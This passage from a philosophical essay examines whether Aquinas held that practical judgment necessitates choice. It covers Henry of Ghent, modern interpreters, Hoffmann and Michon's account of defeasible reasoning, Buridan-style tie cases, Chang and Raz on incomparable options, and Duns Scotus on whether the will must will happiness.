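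On Henry's theory, the patient can judge that he should give up sweets, find no fault with the judgment, and eat one anyway, but it is hard to see why he would. Hoffmann and Michon argue that if he had a reason to eat it, he would revise his judgment and would not need to act against it. In a 2024 master's thesis comparing Aquinas with Henry, Srdoc reports a similar criticism by Hoffmann, that Henry treats the possibility of taking the second-best option as a brute fact. Henry secures the ability to do otherwise in a case where the person has no reason left to use it.

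### Four readings of Aquinas

Modern interpreters disagree about whether Henry was right about Aquinas. Hoffmann and Michon sort them by whether the intellect fully accounts for the final judgment or the will contributes something of its own, and by whether factors outside the person's control make the judgment inevitable. All four resulting readings include what Scott MacDonald calls the Doctrine of Essential Motivation, that people always have a reason for what they will.

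Jeffrey Hause's reading is closest to Henry's. According to Hoffmann and Michon, he thinks that reading Aquinas as an intellectualist and a compatibilist is at least well founded, although Srdoc finds that Hause gives no clear opinion on compatibilism. The reading has good textual support. Aquinas writes in the *Summa* that the will's movement by nature follows the judgment of reason, and that we choose what we judge, after deliberating, that we should do. In *De veritate* he says that a judgment about what to do now can never be contrary to our desire. These texts strongly support R1, but they leave open whether the judgment itself is inevitable. If the judgment is inevitable, Aquinas has to explain how choices can be as free from necessity as he insists they are in *On Evil*.

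MacDonald also explains the judgment through the intellect, but he takes Aquinas to be a libertarian, someone who holds that we have free choice and that it is incompatible with determinism. He relies on passages in *De veritate* where Aquinas says that human beings can judge their own judgments. For example, the patient judges that he should give up sweets, then asks whether the doctor's manner impressed him too much. Since he might assess his first judgment differently, he might choose differently. People do reassess their judgments in this way, which explains how they can correct themselves. But the patient's assessment is another act of the intellect, and it may be as inevitable as his first judgment. Hoffmann and Michon note that MacDonald mentions this problem but does not solve it.

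David Gallagher holds that the will helps determine the content of the final judgment. He can cite *De veritate*, where Aquinas says that however much reason prefers one option, a person does not accept it as the thing to be done until her will inclines to it, since "the will does not follow reason of necessity." This sounds like Henry's view, and it seems to contradict the text about judgment and desire that supports Hause's reading. Hoffmann and Michon reconcile the two texts by saying that a judgment becomes final only when the will adheres to it. On this view, the patient may find the case for giving up sweets stronger and still not have finally judged that he should. Once he has made that judgment, he will choose accordingly.

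Gallagher's reading accounts for more of the texts than the other two, but it also has a difficulty. If the will adheres to one judgment because of a further judgment, we can ask whether that further judgment was up to the person. If it adheres without a further judgment, then part of what makes the choice happen has no reason of its own.

Robert Pasnau also gives the will an independent role but reads Aquinas as a compatibilist. On this reading, a person can reject a practical judgment if it conflicts with her long-term goals and settled desires. These do not come from reason alone, but given the whole state of the universe, they make her choice inevitable. When Aquinas says that choices are not necessary, he means only that people do not always and unchangeably choose the same thing. The patient gives up sweets because he wants to see his grandchildren grow up, and someone who cared less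 about that might not.

Pasnau plausibly explains how people resist an immediate attraction, but his reading of "not necessary" is strained. Aquinas contrasts human beings with animals, whose options depend on their circumstances in this way, and says that people can accept or refuse what their passions incline them toward. Hoffmann and Michon add that Pasnau gives no textual evidence that higher-level desires necessitate choice.

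Writers in this debate use labels differently. Srdoc uses "voluntarist" for anyone who denies that reason determines the will, and counts MacDonald as one.

Hoffmann and Michon also have an indirect argument against both compatibilist readings. Aquinas considers other supposed threats to free choice, such as God's foreknowledge and the influence of the stars, which many people in his time thought governed events on earth. He responds by denying that our choices are necessary, whereas a compatibilist could have said that they are necessary but still free. He says the stars can affect the senses but cannot act directly on the intellect or the will, which are not material. These responses are good evidence of what he would have wanted to say about the final judgment, though he might have wanted to avoid intellectual determinism and failed.

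### Whether Aquinas changed his mind

Some scholars explain the conflicting texts by assigning them to different periods. The historian Odon Lottin argued that Aquinas moved away from intellectual determinism around 1270 and gave the will a new independence in question 6 of *On Evil*. The theologian Bernard Lonergan adopted this view. Daniel Westberg later argued against it, and Srdoc sides with Westberg.

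The question stands between a series on original sin and another on venial sin, where a reader would hardly expect a general treatment of choice. The dates are uncertain, but the German article *Philosophie und Theologie der Freiheit* reports that Lottin placed the question earlier than the part of the *Summa* on human action.

The order of the texts counts against the view that Aquinas simply moved from determinism to freedom. He had already written that the will does not follow reason of necessity in *De veritate*, which dates from his first period as a master in Paris, in the late 1250s. The statement that the will's movement naturally follows reason's judgment, which sounds more deterministic, comes from the later *Summa*. Aquinas may have changed how he explained the will's part in choosing, and his later works distinguish more clearly between exercise and specification.

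### A trip to New York

Hoffmann and Michon accept that people choose in line with their final judgments, but argue that those judgments are not inevitable. They propose that a person's reasons support her judgment without making it follow necessarily. They reject two other ways of keeping choice open. The first is that she could have had different beliefs or desires. This is true but compatible with determinism, since it may mean only that she would have had them if her childhood had been different. The second is Henry's view that she can choose against her judgment.

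They draw on Elizabeth Anscombe, a twentieth-century philosopher who wrote about reasoning that ends in action. A simple practical inference has one premise that gives an end and another that gives a means. For example, a traveller needs to get to New York quickly, and flying is the fastest way there, so she should fly. Nothing is wrong with this inference, but she can overturn it without discovering that either premise is false. She may conclude that she should drive if she remembers that she also wants to save money, or that she should stay at home if she thinks she should spend more time with her family.

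Saving money counts against the means but leaves the end of getting to New York in place, while time with her family counts against going at all. Adding either premise blocks a conclusion that was sound before. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, and logicians call it non-monotonic. In a valid deduction, by contrast, the conclusion still follows when we add premises. If every whole is greater than its part and this pie is a whole, then the pie is greater than its part, whatever else we learn about it.

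Even when only one means will achieve an end, the agent doesn't have to choose it, because he can give up the end. A traveller who can get from Boston to New York in under two hours only by plane can give up arriving that soon, just as the person who needed a ship could give up the crossing. Hoffmann and Michon connect this with Aquinas's answer to the objector in the *Summa*. Aquinas says that our conclusions about action follow from premises that are necessary only conditionally. For example, if someone runs, he must be in motion, but he can stop running.

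The account also fits the reply that the will can put an obstacle in the way of a sufficient cause. Removing a consideration drops a premise from the inference, and considering an opposing side adds one. The patient who has concluded that he should give up sweets may add the premise that he should not refuse every occasion for pleasure, and then decide to have cake at his daughter's wedding. Aquinas similarly describes an incontinent person, who gives in to a passion, as reasoning from a rival premise.

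But reasoning can be defeasible without being free. A doctor sees a child with a fever and a rash and concludes that the child probably has measles. She then learns that the child has had the vaccine, and withdraws the conclusion. Her inference was defeasible, but she did not choose what to conclude at either stage. The New York example does not rule out that the thought of saving money might come to the traveller as inevitably as the news about the vaccine came to the doctor. Hoffmann and Michon themselves say that premises lead necessarily to their conclusion if no other premises are considered. So they need to show that more than one conclusion is open to the traveller even given everything she actually considers.

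### Reasons for this and reasons for this rather than that

Hoffmann and Michon try to do so by distinguishing technical from practical reasoning. In technical reasoning, an agent takes certain ends for granted and looks for the best way to achieve them. A physician who wants to save a patient decides against amputation because a less invasive treatment will work. She has what Hoffmann and Michon call a contrastive reason, a reason to do this *rather than* that. Once she has considered all the medical factors, her reasons settle what she should do as a physician. Hoffmann and Michon accept that in this kind of reasoning, the reasons necessitate the conclusion.

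Practical reasoning, in their sense, concerns life as a whole. An army physician may stop trying to save one patient because the chances are poor and she could do more good elsewhere. She cannot learn from medicine how to weigh this man's life against the needs of the army. She has a reason to stay and a reason to go, and whichever she does, her reason will explain it, but it may not explain why she did that rather than the other. Similarly, if the traveller drives to New York to save money, that explains why she drove. It only partly explains why she drove rather than flew, since flying would have saved time, which she also cared about.

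An opponent can say that the physician should combine all her ends, medical and military, and work out which action is best overall. She would then have an overall contrastive reason, which would settle the matter. Hoffmann and Michon reply that this assumes a limited set of ends that she can compare. In life as a whole, they say, there may be infinitely many ends to consider, or she may be unable to rank the ones she has.

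The appeal to infinitely many ends does not help much, because however many reasons against flying the traveller could think of, she will think of only a few before she books. The opponent will ask whether those few settle her judgment. It matters more that some ends cannot be ranked. If nothing makes either money or time more important to her, she can have both clearly in mind and her reasons will still leave two conclusions open.

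This gives Aquinas an answer for some choices but perhaps not for all, because many people rank their ends. A patient who calmly judges that his health matters more than sweets has a reason to give them up rather than eat them, and the opponent will say that this reason necessitates his choice. Hoffmann and Michon could reply that he can still consider an end he has not yet ranked, such as pleasing the friend who made the sweets. They could also say that the weight he gives to health is partly up to him, and their account eventually leads to this second reply.

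### Control or only open-endedness

If the physician's reasons leave two actions open, something else must end her deliberation. Hoffmann and Michon say that we must attribute to her a power to give more weight to one set of reasons than to the other, though they admit that Aquinas does not make this point explicitly. She uses this power when she stops deliberating and settles on an action. Another practical inference cannot make her settle, because she would have to settle on that inference too, and so on without end. They argue that the physician herself, rather than chance, settles the matter, and that this is what Aquinas means by the will.

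This makes Aquinas a believer in agent causation, the view that a person causes her choices in a way that does not reduce to earlier events causing them. It also limits how fully a choice can be explained. In an earlier article, *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism* (2007), Hoffmann says that the angels all made their first choice for reasons, but that we cannot fully explain why some acted on an adequate reason and others on an inadequate one. He thinks the main features of this account also apply to human choice.

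A critic can object that this makes the choice a matter of luck. Suppose two physicians have the same history, the same patient and the same reasons in mind, but one stays and the other goes. They do not differ until they choose, so nothing about either of them explains why they choose differently. Saying that each physician caused her own choice identifies who made it, but does not explain how she controlled which choice she made.

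Hoffmann and Michon answer that demanding a contrastive reason for every choice already rules out the ability to do otherwise. They are right that the demand is too strong as a test of rationality. Each physician acts for a reason she accepts, and neither does anything she judges she should not do. But the critic is asking about control, which need not mean asking for another reason, since a choice that would be rational either way can still go one way by luck.

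Hoffmann and Michon's proposal improves on Henry's. Henry's patient can reach a final judgment and then act against it for no reason that he himself recognises as good enough, whereas theirs always acts on the judgment he has settled on. Yet Hoffmann's complaint about brute facts applies here too, in a milder form, because the weighting that comes before the judgment is left unexplained, as the choice after it is in Henry's account. By Hoffmann and Michon's own strict definitions, this makes Aquinas a voluntarist.

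They can therefore accept R1, R2, and even R3, and still say that X was free because she could have judged differently at *t*₀. Whether that is enough depends on whether a person can control something that her reasons leave undecided. A compatibilist thinks that she controls her choice by responding to her reasons, and that leaving the outcome open gives her no more control. A libertarian thinks that responding to reasons is not enough if the past has already settled how she will respond. Aquinas agrees with the libertarian that free choice requires real alternatives. His example of health and pleasure shows how a person can have a reason for each, but not how she controls which reason she acts on.

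## Two equally good options

Another objector in the same article of the *Summa* argues that we choose of necessity, using the example of a hungry man who stands between two equally appetising and equally distant portions of food. Nothing moves him towards one more than the other. The objector credits Plato with the example, but he has in mind a passage in Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, where the man is as thirsty as he is hungry and stands between food and drink. Aristotle was mocking the idea that the earth stays still because it has no more reason to go one way than another.

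The objector uses the tie as a step towards a claim about all choices:

1. If two options are exactly equal, a person cannot choose one of them over the other.
2. If she cannot choose an option that equals its rival, still less can she choose one that looks worse.
3. So if one option looks best, she cannot choose any other.
4. Every choice is of something that looks in some way better, so every choice is necessary.

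If this is right, the patient who thinks his health matters more than sweets cannot choose the sweets.

Aquinas replies in *Of Choice, Which Is An Act Of The Will* that if two things are equal "under one aspect", we can still consider some way in which one is better, and the will then inclines to that one. For example, the hungry man may notice that the portion on his left is hotter.

Although Aquinas does not say so, this also answers step 2. Just as one of two equal-sized portions can be hotter, a smaller portion can be hotter than a larger one, which gives the man a reason to take it. The reply applies the point about partial goods to a pair of objects, each of which may have something the other lacks.

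The reply assumes that seemingly equal options always differ in some way that could favour one of them, and that the man will settle on one such difference. But suppose the portion on the left is hotter and the one on the right is fresher. He can then find that each is better in one respect, and he still has to decide between heat and freshness.

Aquinas does not say what happens if the portions do not differ in any way that matters. Earlier in the same question, he describes choice as taking one thing in preference to another and says it implies a previous comparison. If a man compares the portions, finds no difference and takes the left one, he has not chosen it over the right one in this sense, though he may well have chosen to eat.

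Eleonore Stump and Norman Kretzmann, two modern interpreters of Aquinas, claim that on his view the will itself selects among options that the intellect finds equally good. Jeffrey Hause objects to this reading, and Aquinas's reply about the hungry man supports him. In that reply, reason first considers a point in which one option is superior, and the will's inclination follows. Stump and Kretzmann could answer that the will moves reason to look for such a point. That is true on Aquinas's theory, but it is different from selecting an option without reason's help, which Aquinas never describes in the reply.

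### Al-Ghazali's dates and Buridan's ass

More than a century and a half earlier, the Persian theologian al-Ghazali (about 1058–1111) had described a case designed to rule out the kind of answer Aquinas gives. The Andalusian philosopher Averroes (1126–1198) quotes it in *Tahafut al Tahafut* (*The Incoherence of the Incoherence*) to refute it.

In this dispute about God, some philosophers held that the world has always existed, because nothing could have distinguished one moment for God to begin it from any other. Al-Ghazali answered that it is the nature of a will to distinguish like from like, and that asking why it does so is like asking why knowledge grasps what can be known. The philosophers thought that no human will could do this. If a thirsty man has two cups of water that suit his purpose equally well, they said, he can take one only if he thinks it more beautiful, lighter or nearer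 his right hand, or favours it for some hidden reason. Aquinas says something very close to this about the hungry man.

Al-Ghazali then supposes that a man badly wants two dates but can take only one, and that neither is more beautiful, nearer or easier to reach. He considers it absurd that the man would stand there hungry for ever, so he concludes that the man has a power, distinct from his desire, to "differentiate between two similar things".

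Averroes replies that the man does not differentiate between the dates or prefer one to the other. Either one gives him what he wanted. He prefers taking a date to leaving both, and this preference is enough to explain why he does not starve.

Averroes seems to be right about what the man prefers, so al-Ghazali's example does not prove that people have a special power to prefer one of two equals. But Averroes does not explain why the man reaches to the left. Al-Ghazali's power does not explain it either, since saying that the man has a power to take one of two similar dates only means that he can. The seventeenth-century philosopher Leibniz later proposed that perceptions too slight for us to notice always decide the choice. Perhaps they do, but this would not help Aquinas, because a person cannot *consider* a point of superiority that she does not notice.

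The best-known version of the puzzle is about an ass that starves between two equal piles of hay. It is named after Jean Buridan (about 1300–after 1358), a philosopher at Paris, but the ass does not appear in his known writings. Later writers seem to have invented it to mock his theory of the will.

As De Wulf describes that theory, every good that the intellect presents attracts the will, and if we gave in to the attraction, we would necessarily take whichever good seemed greater. But the will can suspend its choice and have reason examine the alternatives again, any number of times. Once it accepts reason's judgment, it necessarily chooses what appears to be the greater good. Zupko (1998) similarly writes in *Buridan, John* that, for Buridan, freedom lies in our ability to defer a choice when the goodness of the alternatives seems doubtful.

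This is a sensible account of the woman with the job offer, who may learn something useful if she waits a week. It is less useful in an exact tie, where neither option is better and further thought will not change that, so the joke about the ass has some point. But Buridan could have replied that waiting is itself an option, and that a hungry animal has good reason to think it worse than eating from either pile. That gives the animal a reason to eat now, but still no reason to pick one pile over the other.

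### Picking and choosing

In a 1977 article, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. Their definition, quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, is that choosing means taking one of several alternatives where the act "is determined by the differences in one's preferences" over them. Someone without such differences in preference, such as a shopper facing identical cans of soup, can only pick.

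A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays points out that a shopper who always takes the can on the left may be indifferent between the cans, even if she seems to prefer that one. She may have adopted the habit because she is indifferent, to save herself from deciding each time. Her reasons explain the habit, but they would have supported always taking the can on the right just as well. *The Concept of Picking* claims more generally that when reasons do not single out one option, the agent must fall back on a causal process unrelated to reasons.

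People still pick for a reason. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, describes picking as an arbitrary selection based on considerations in favour of the thing selected. A shopper takes a can of soup because she wants soup, but she has no reason to take that can rather than the equally good one beside it.

Averroes's man picks a date, and the hungry man can pick a dinner. These cases show that step 1 of the objector's argument is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can *prefer* one of two exactly equal options, which is true, or that nobody can *take* one, which is false. If the objector means the second, his argument fails at step 1.

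But this answer is narrower than Aquinas's. The hungry man can pick either portion because neither is better. If one is better, he can no longer pick in this sense, and the objector may still be right that he must take the better one. Picking also doesn't show that anyone has free choice, since a person could let a coin toss settle every tie and lose nothing she cares about.

### The small-improvement test

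Many people who cannot decide between two options would be unwilling to toss a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. One way to check whether they are equally good is to improve one slightly and see whether it becomes the better option.

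If the two dates are exactly equal and someone puts a drop of honey, which the man likes, on the left one, he should now take the left one. Suppose the law firm offers the musician another hundred dollars a year. The legal career is now better than it was, but if she couldn't decide before, she probably still can't. If both careers had been worth exactly 50 on some scale, the raise might have taken law to 50.1, and she should have chosen law.

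Let A be the original legal career, A+ the improved one and B the musical career. The test then yields this argument:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other.

None of the three usual relations (better, worse and equally good) holds between the two careers. Standard decision theory rules out such cases with an assumption called completeness.

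One objection is that the musician may not know which career is better. A traveller who lifts two suitcases may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after adding a sock to one, but each suitcase still has an exact weight. Similarly, one career may in fact be slightly better, even if the musician cannot tell. If so, her freedom to choose either would depend on her ignorance, and she would lose it if she learned more.

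Chang replies with an example in which ignorance is less plausible. You compare rocky road ice cream and mango sorbet only by how they taste to you now, and neither tastes better. Adding marshmallows improves the rocky road, but still neither tastes better. You have some authority about how things taste to you, so it would be odd to insist that one dessert had been tastier to you all along. Chang accepts that we have less authority about careers, but she thinks we can sometimes be certain enough about what matters in them too.

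Others, such as the philosopher John Broome, explain these cases by vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. "Better" may also have borderline cases, in which it is neither true nor false that law is better than music. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome's main argument for this view relies on a principle with many counterexamples, but the view has other support, including that everyone already accepts that language is vague. If the view is correct, step 3 is not strictly true, and the musician's reasons still do not determine which career to choose.

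### What remains when neither option wins

Raz thinks that when the reasons for two options are incomparable, both options are *eligible*, meaning that it is reasonable to take either and not unreasonable to pass either up. We then do what we want. For example, if you can have a banana or a pear and you want the banana, you take it.

Chang asks what wanting the banana adds to the reasons for taking it. If the want is a further reason, Raz has made an exception to his own view that wants are not reasons. If the reason is the banana's creaminess, he has counted it twice, because it was already among the reasons that failed to decide the choice. Raz may instead mean that the want works like an intention, which it would be irrational to drop without cause. But then he treats incomparable options the same way as equal ones.

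However, if Hoffmann and Michon are right that a person needs no reason to take the banana rather than the pear, she can take the banana for its creaminess without counting the creaminess twice.

Chang's deeper disagreement with Raz is about what justifies a choice. She holds that a choice is justified only if the options stand in some positive relation, such as one being better. If they are truly incomparable, a person cannot choose or even pick, and can only "plump" for one, which Chang describes as going for it without any reason. She thinks this does not match experience. Someone who decides on law after a long struggle may do so because she needs financial security, and would be surprised to hear that she had decided without any reason.

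Chang concludes that options in hard choices are usually comparable. In other work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, she proposes a fourth relation, being *on a par*. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they are too different to be exactly equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that final sculptor, and Chang thinks that one small step along the series cannot make comparable artists incomparable. So Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. The premise about small steps is doubtful, since similar reasoning about single hairs would prove that nobody is bald.

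Chang says that when two options are on a par, the reasons the facts give us don't settle the choice, but we can create a further reason by committing ourselves to one option. This also helps us avoid switching between options at a loss. A musician who feels free to switch between careers that are on a par might move to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical one, and then pay to get her first career back. If she has committed herself to music, she has a reason not to make the first switch.

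### Which case the argument about partial goods requires

Aquinas's claim that no partial good compels the will *by itself* is about single objects, so it does not require two options to be tied or incomparable. Comparing options matters when a critic says that a person's judgment of which is better compels her choice. An exact tie does little to help Aquinas answer this objection.

Both dates lack the same things. Their limits might give the man a reason to leave both and save his appetite for dinner, but not to take one rather than the other. The legal and musical careers, by contrast, each offer something the other lacks, since a legal career lacks the music and a musical career may lack the security.

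A small improvement to one option also breaks a tie. If a drop of honey on one date ends the man's freedom to take either, that freedom cannot be what Aquinas is defending, since he thinks people stay free when one option is clearly better in some respect. For example, the musician can still reasonably choose either career after the law firm raises its offer.

So the argument requires goods that a person's reasons do not rank exactly. These goods could be on a par, in Chang's sense, or incomparable, in Raz's. Parity is closer to the power of weighting reasons that Hoffmann and Michon attribute to the army physician. If Chang is right that we can only plump between incomparable options, Aquinas would need parity, because he regards choice as the act of a rational power.

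Such cases may be common. Raz believes that we usually have several reasonable options, and Chang agrees, though she does not think the options are incomparable. But the patient who ranks his health above sweets regards the two as neither equally good nor incomparable.

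## Happiness in general, and the freedom not to think of it

Aquinas makes happiness the exception to his claim that goods leave us free. He thinks that anyone who wills anything at all must will to be happy. He makes this exception because it is much harder to say anything against happiness, if happiness is a condition that lacks no good. By contrast, a patient who ranks health above sweets can still find something to say for the sweets.

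Duns Scotus, in *Ordinatio I/D1/Q4*, denies that there is an exception. The *Ordinatio* is his own revision of lectures on the standard theology textbook of the time. In this question he asks whether a person who has the last end in mind must enjoy it. To "enjoy" (*frui*) something, in the technical sense used here, is to love it for its own sake by an act of will.

People can think of the last end more or less definitely. Someone may think of happiness in general, with no view about where to find it. A Christian may think of it as something in particular, namely God, whom she believes in but does not see. Aquinas and Scotus both suppose that the blessed see God clearly. Scotus spends most of the question on happiness in general. The woman with the job offer would be thinking of it if she stopped comparing the salary with her evenings and asked herself whether she wanted to be happy at all.

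### Three arguments for necessity

Duns Scotus reports three arguments that an agent who thinks of happiness in general has to will it. The first comes from Aquinas, who argues that the will has to want the last end just as the intellect has to accept first principles.

The second argument is about participation. A person wills each thing because it is good, and each good thing is good by sharing in the supreme good. If she wills everything else because of this one good, she wills that good necessarily.

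The third argument resembles Aquinas's own main argument. The will can fail to will a thing only if the thing has some defect or bad side. Happiness in general has neither, so the will cannot fail to will it.

According to Scotus, the people who argue this way admit that a believer can know that happiness lies in God and still not embrace God, for example by committing a mortal sin she knows to be incompatible with him. Scotus thinks this admission undermines their arguments. Someone who thinks of happiness as God has the whole idea of happiness in mind and still sees no defect in it. If the absence of defects compelled the will, it ought to compel her at least as strongly as it compels someone with only a vague idea of happiness. Lex Christianorum's blog post *Duns Scotus on Pursuit of Happiness* (2011) reports the same objection in a later part of the *Ordinatio*.

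Aquinas can reply that the believer accepts that God lacks nothing but does not yet see it. This reply does not help with happiness in general, because a person who thinks of a condition lacking no good needs no further proof that it lacks none.

### The stone that removes its obstacle

Scotus's main argument against necessity starts from the stone that falls by its own nature. It stays up only if something overcomes its weight, and if it can push the obstacle aside, it does so as necessarily as it falls. A heavy stone on a thin branch, for instance, breaks the branch. Duns Scotus generalises from this:

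1. Whatever acts of necessity when nothing impedes it also necessarily removes an impediment, if it can.
2. Suppose that the will, when nothing impedes it, wills happiness of necessity.
3. A person cannot will what she is not thinking of, so not thinking of happiness is an impediment to willing it.
4. The will can remove this impediment by keeping the intellect's attention on happiness.
5. So the will necessarily keeps the intellect's attention on happiness.
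6. But people turn their attention from happiness to other things.
7. So the supposition in step 2 is false.

Aquinas cannot easily reject step 6, because his own account of exercise depends on a person's power to stop thinking of any object whatever. Scotus in effect asks how she could have this power if nature bound her will to happiness, since a falling stone cannot choose to leave a branch in its way.

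An obvious reply is that the necessity is only conditional. The will must will happiness if the intellect presents it, but nothing obliges the will to bring that condition about. Scotus answers that the stone's necessity is also conditional, since the stone falls only if nothing stops it, yet it still removes what stops it. Step 1 already covers things whose necessity is conditional in this way.

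The reply is better than this answer suggests. Scotus's opponents hold that the woman cannot think of happiness without willing it, and everyone agrees that she cannot will it without thinking of it. It follows only that she does both or neither. To conclude that she must keep thinking of happiness, Scotus needs a further claim about how inclinations work.

He offers one in response to a more careful version of the reply. An obstacle in the strict sense overpowers a thing, as the branch does when it holds the stone up. A missing thought is only the absence of something that has to happen before the will can act, so it does not overpower the will. The difference is real, since fire necessarily burns the straw it touches but does not have to bring more straw within reach.

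Scotus answers that if an agent acts necessarily, the necessity must come from something within the agent. The thought of happiness is in the intellect and adds nothing to the will. So if the will has to embrace happiness once the intellect thinks of it, the will must already have been bound to happiness. That should affect how the will directs the intellect, since the will can turn attention toward happiness, whereas fire cannot fetch the straw it burns.

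An opponent might avoid this by tracing the necessity to the object instead. *La destinazione della volontà* (Soliani 2025), an Italian study of Scotus's criticism of Aquinas, explains Scotus's reply in his *Quodlibet*, a set of disputed questions from about 1305 to 1307. Scotus argues that if the object were the source of the necessity, it would be the chief active cause of the act of will, which his opponents do not want to say. Aquinas could reply that the object settles what a person wills, while the will itself accounts for her willing at all. An object could then necessitate what she wills without being the chief cause of the act.

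### Wanting an end and wanting to think of it

Duns Scotus also considers the reply that the will tends necessarily to happiness but is free to *think* about happiness or not, since thinking about it is only a partial good. He rejects this because he believes that necessity extends to whatever lies between the will and its end. If the will necessarily tends to happiness and can do so only by way of a thought, it tends to the thought with the same necessity. Otherwise something necessary would depend on something that is not necessary.

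Aquinas similarly holds that a person who necessarily wants happiness also necessarily wants whatever she sees that happiness requires. But his rule concerns what she needs in order to *be* happy, while Scotus's concerns what she needs in order to *will* happiness. These requirements can differ. A woman driving home wants very much to be there. She could not want this if she had never thought of it, but she does not need to keep the thought in mind to get there, and she will drive better if she thinks about the road.

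Scotus mentions the objection that the will does not want the thought of the end in the way it wants the end. He answers that we want our act of will because of its object, and want the thought because of the act. This is plausible when someone already has what she wants. A person enjoying a piece of music tries to keep listening, because listening is how she has it. But a person who thinks of happiness in general does not have happiness yet, and she loses none of it by thinking of something else. The argument is therefore stronger against a necessary enjoyment of the end than against a necessary desire for it. Scotus separates the two later in the question, where he says that wanting a good for oneself is not an act of enjoyment.

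Scotus seems to have been unsure which version of the argument was best. The question contains a lettered list of principles, with notes on which follow from which. He prefers the principle that a power which acts necessarily on only the most perfect object continues to act as long as it can. This version requires a person who has started thinking of happiness to continue while she can, but it does not require anyone to start. Scotus remarks that the stronger conclusion would be more absurd but follows less clearly.

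Opponents could accept this principle and say that the intellect drifts from happiness when an image comes to mind unbidden, and that the will never abandons happiness by itself. Scotus replies that we experience ourselves turning from the thought of our end as freely as from any other thought. He adds that the end ought to hold the intellect's attention better than anything else, so if the intellect leaves it, the will must be responsible. The opponents answer that we think of the end only through general notions, which are hard to hold in mind, while images of particular things keep intruding. They quote Augustine's remark that images get in the way as soon as we try to think what truth is.

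Images probably explain much of our wandering attention, but Scotus needs only one case in which someone could have kept thinking about happiness and decided not to. Such cases are easy to find, as when a philosopher puts aside an essay on happiness to answer a letter. Aquinas would agree that they occur, so he and Scotus still disagree about step 1, not about the facts.

Scotus also argues from the case of the damned, who know what the last end is. They do not love it for its own sake, because that would be a supremely good act, and he thinks they cannot want it for themselves either, because they know it is impossible for them. The second claim is doubtful, since a widower may wish his wife were alive although he knows she will not come back.

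### An inclination and an act

Duns Scotus himself holds that the will is not compelled to enjoy happiness in general, any more than it is compelled to enjoy the things people want for the sake of happiness.

In a passage that Lex Christianorum quotes from the later part of the *Ordinatio*, Scotus says that people in this life want happiness "for the most part". He also holds that the will has a natural inclination to its own perfection, which it could not lose without ceasing to be a will. He connects this inclination with one of two "affections" that he finds in the will, the one for a person's own advantage. But an inclination is not yet an act. A person can be inclined to happiness at a moment when she is not willing it, just as a stone on a table is inclined to fall even though it is not falling.

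This gives Duns Scotus an answer to Augustine's statement that all people want to be happy. Augustine tells of a comic actor who promised to tell a crowd what they all wanted, and says the actor would have been right if he had told them they wanted to be happy. Scotus points out that the people hurrying to the theatre were not thinking about happiness, so they were not willing it at that moment. He concludes that Augustine must have meant they were ready to will it as soon as they thought of it. In this sense, everyone can want to be happy even though anyone can withhold the act of willing happiness.

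In reply to the comparison with first principles, Scotus grants that ends and means are ordered as principles and conclusions are, but denies that the will must follow that order as the intellect does. If it did, he argues, people would have to will every means to happiness, just as they have to accept every conclusion that follows from true principles. This does not refute Aquinas, who compares only indispensable means to conclusions that follow from the principles. Scotus also claims that evidence makes the intellect assent but no goodness makes the will assent, which may be true but is the point in dispute.

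Soliani reports a better reason, which Scotus gives in the *Quodlibet*. Augustine thought that all human wrongdoing consists in enjoying what we should only use, or using what we should enjoy. A miser, for example, loves money for its own sake when he should want it for what it can do. Scotus says that if the will had to keep ends and means in their proper order, nobody could go wrong in this way. Aquinas could answer that the miser is still pursuing happiness but is mistaken about where it lies. But the example does show that the order among goods does not by itself determine the order in which people love them.

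Scotus thinks the argument from participation can be read in two ways. It could mean that everything good gets its goodness from God as its cause. But a person can will the effect without willing the cause, just as she can see a colour without seeing God, even though Scotus thinks the colour comes from God. The argument could instead mean that she wills each thing by first willing God and then referring the thing to him. Scotus thinks this is false, because every act of will would then involve referring one thing to another.

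### Not willing and willing against

The argument from the absence of defects is the hardest of the three to answer, and Duns Scotus answers it by distinguishing willing against a thing (*nolle*) from merely not willing it (*non velle*). Similarly, a committee member who finds nothing wrong with a motion has no ground for voting against it, but she can still abstain instead of voting for it.

*Scotus's Analysis of the Structure of the Will* (Koszkało 2023) sets out the logic with formulas proposed by the Scotus scholar Antonie Vos. Let W*p* mean that a person wills that *p*, and W~*p* that she wills that not-*p*. These are contraries, so they cannot both be true but can both be false. The contradictory of W*p* is ~W*p*, that she does not will that *p*. Now let *p* be that she is happy. Even if she cannot will that not-*p*, it does not follow that she wills that *p*, because she may will neither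 (~W*p* and ~W~*p*).

Soliani and Koszkało both discuss an objection to this from the *Quodlibet*. The objection is that if the will cannot reject happiness, something in the will must exclude the rejection. An inclination towards happiness cannot exclude it, because people can act against their inclinations. Only an actual act of willing happiness could, so the will must always be willing happiness. Scotus replies that the nature of the power is enough. The will can reject only what has some bad side, and happiness has none, so "willing against happiness" is a contradiction, like "seeing a sound". We can extend his comparison. People cannot see a sound even when they are not seeing a colour, and in the same way the will could be unable to reject happiness even when it is not willing happiness.

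He also explains how a person abstains from willing. She cannot suspend all her willing by an act of will, because she would then be willing something and nothing at the same time. But she can suspend her willing of one object by another act, such as willing not to respond to it until she sees it more distinctly. Someone who thinks about her long-term happiness and decides to leave the subject until after the holidays does something like this. As Koszkało points out, Scotus describes the second act as a willing in the *Quodlibet* and as a willing against in the *Ordinatio*. Even in the *Ordinatio*, though, she wills against her own possible act of willing happiness, not against happiness itself.

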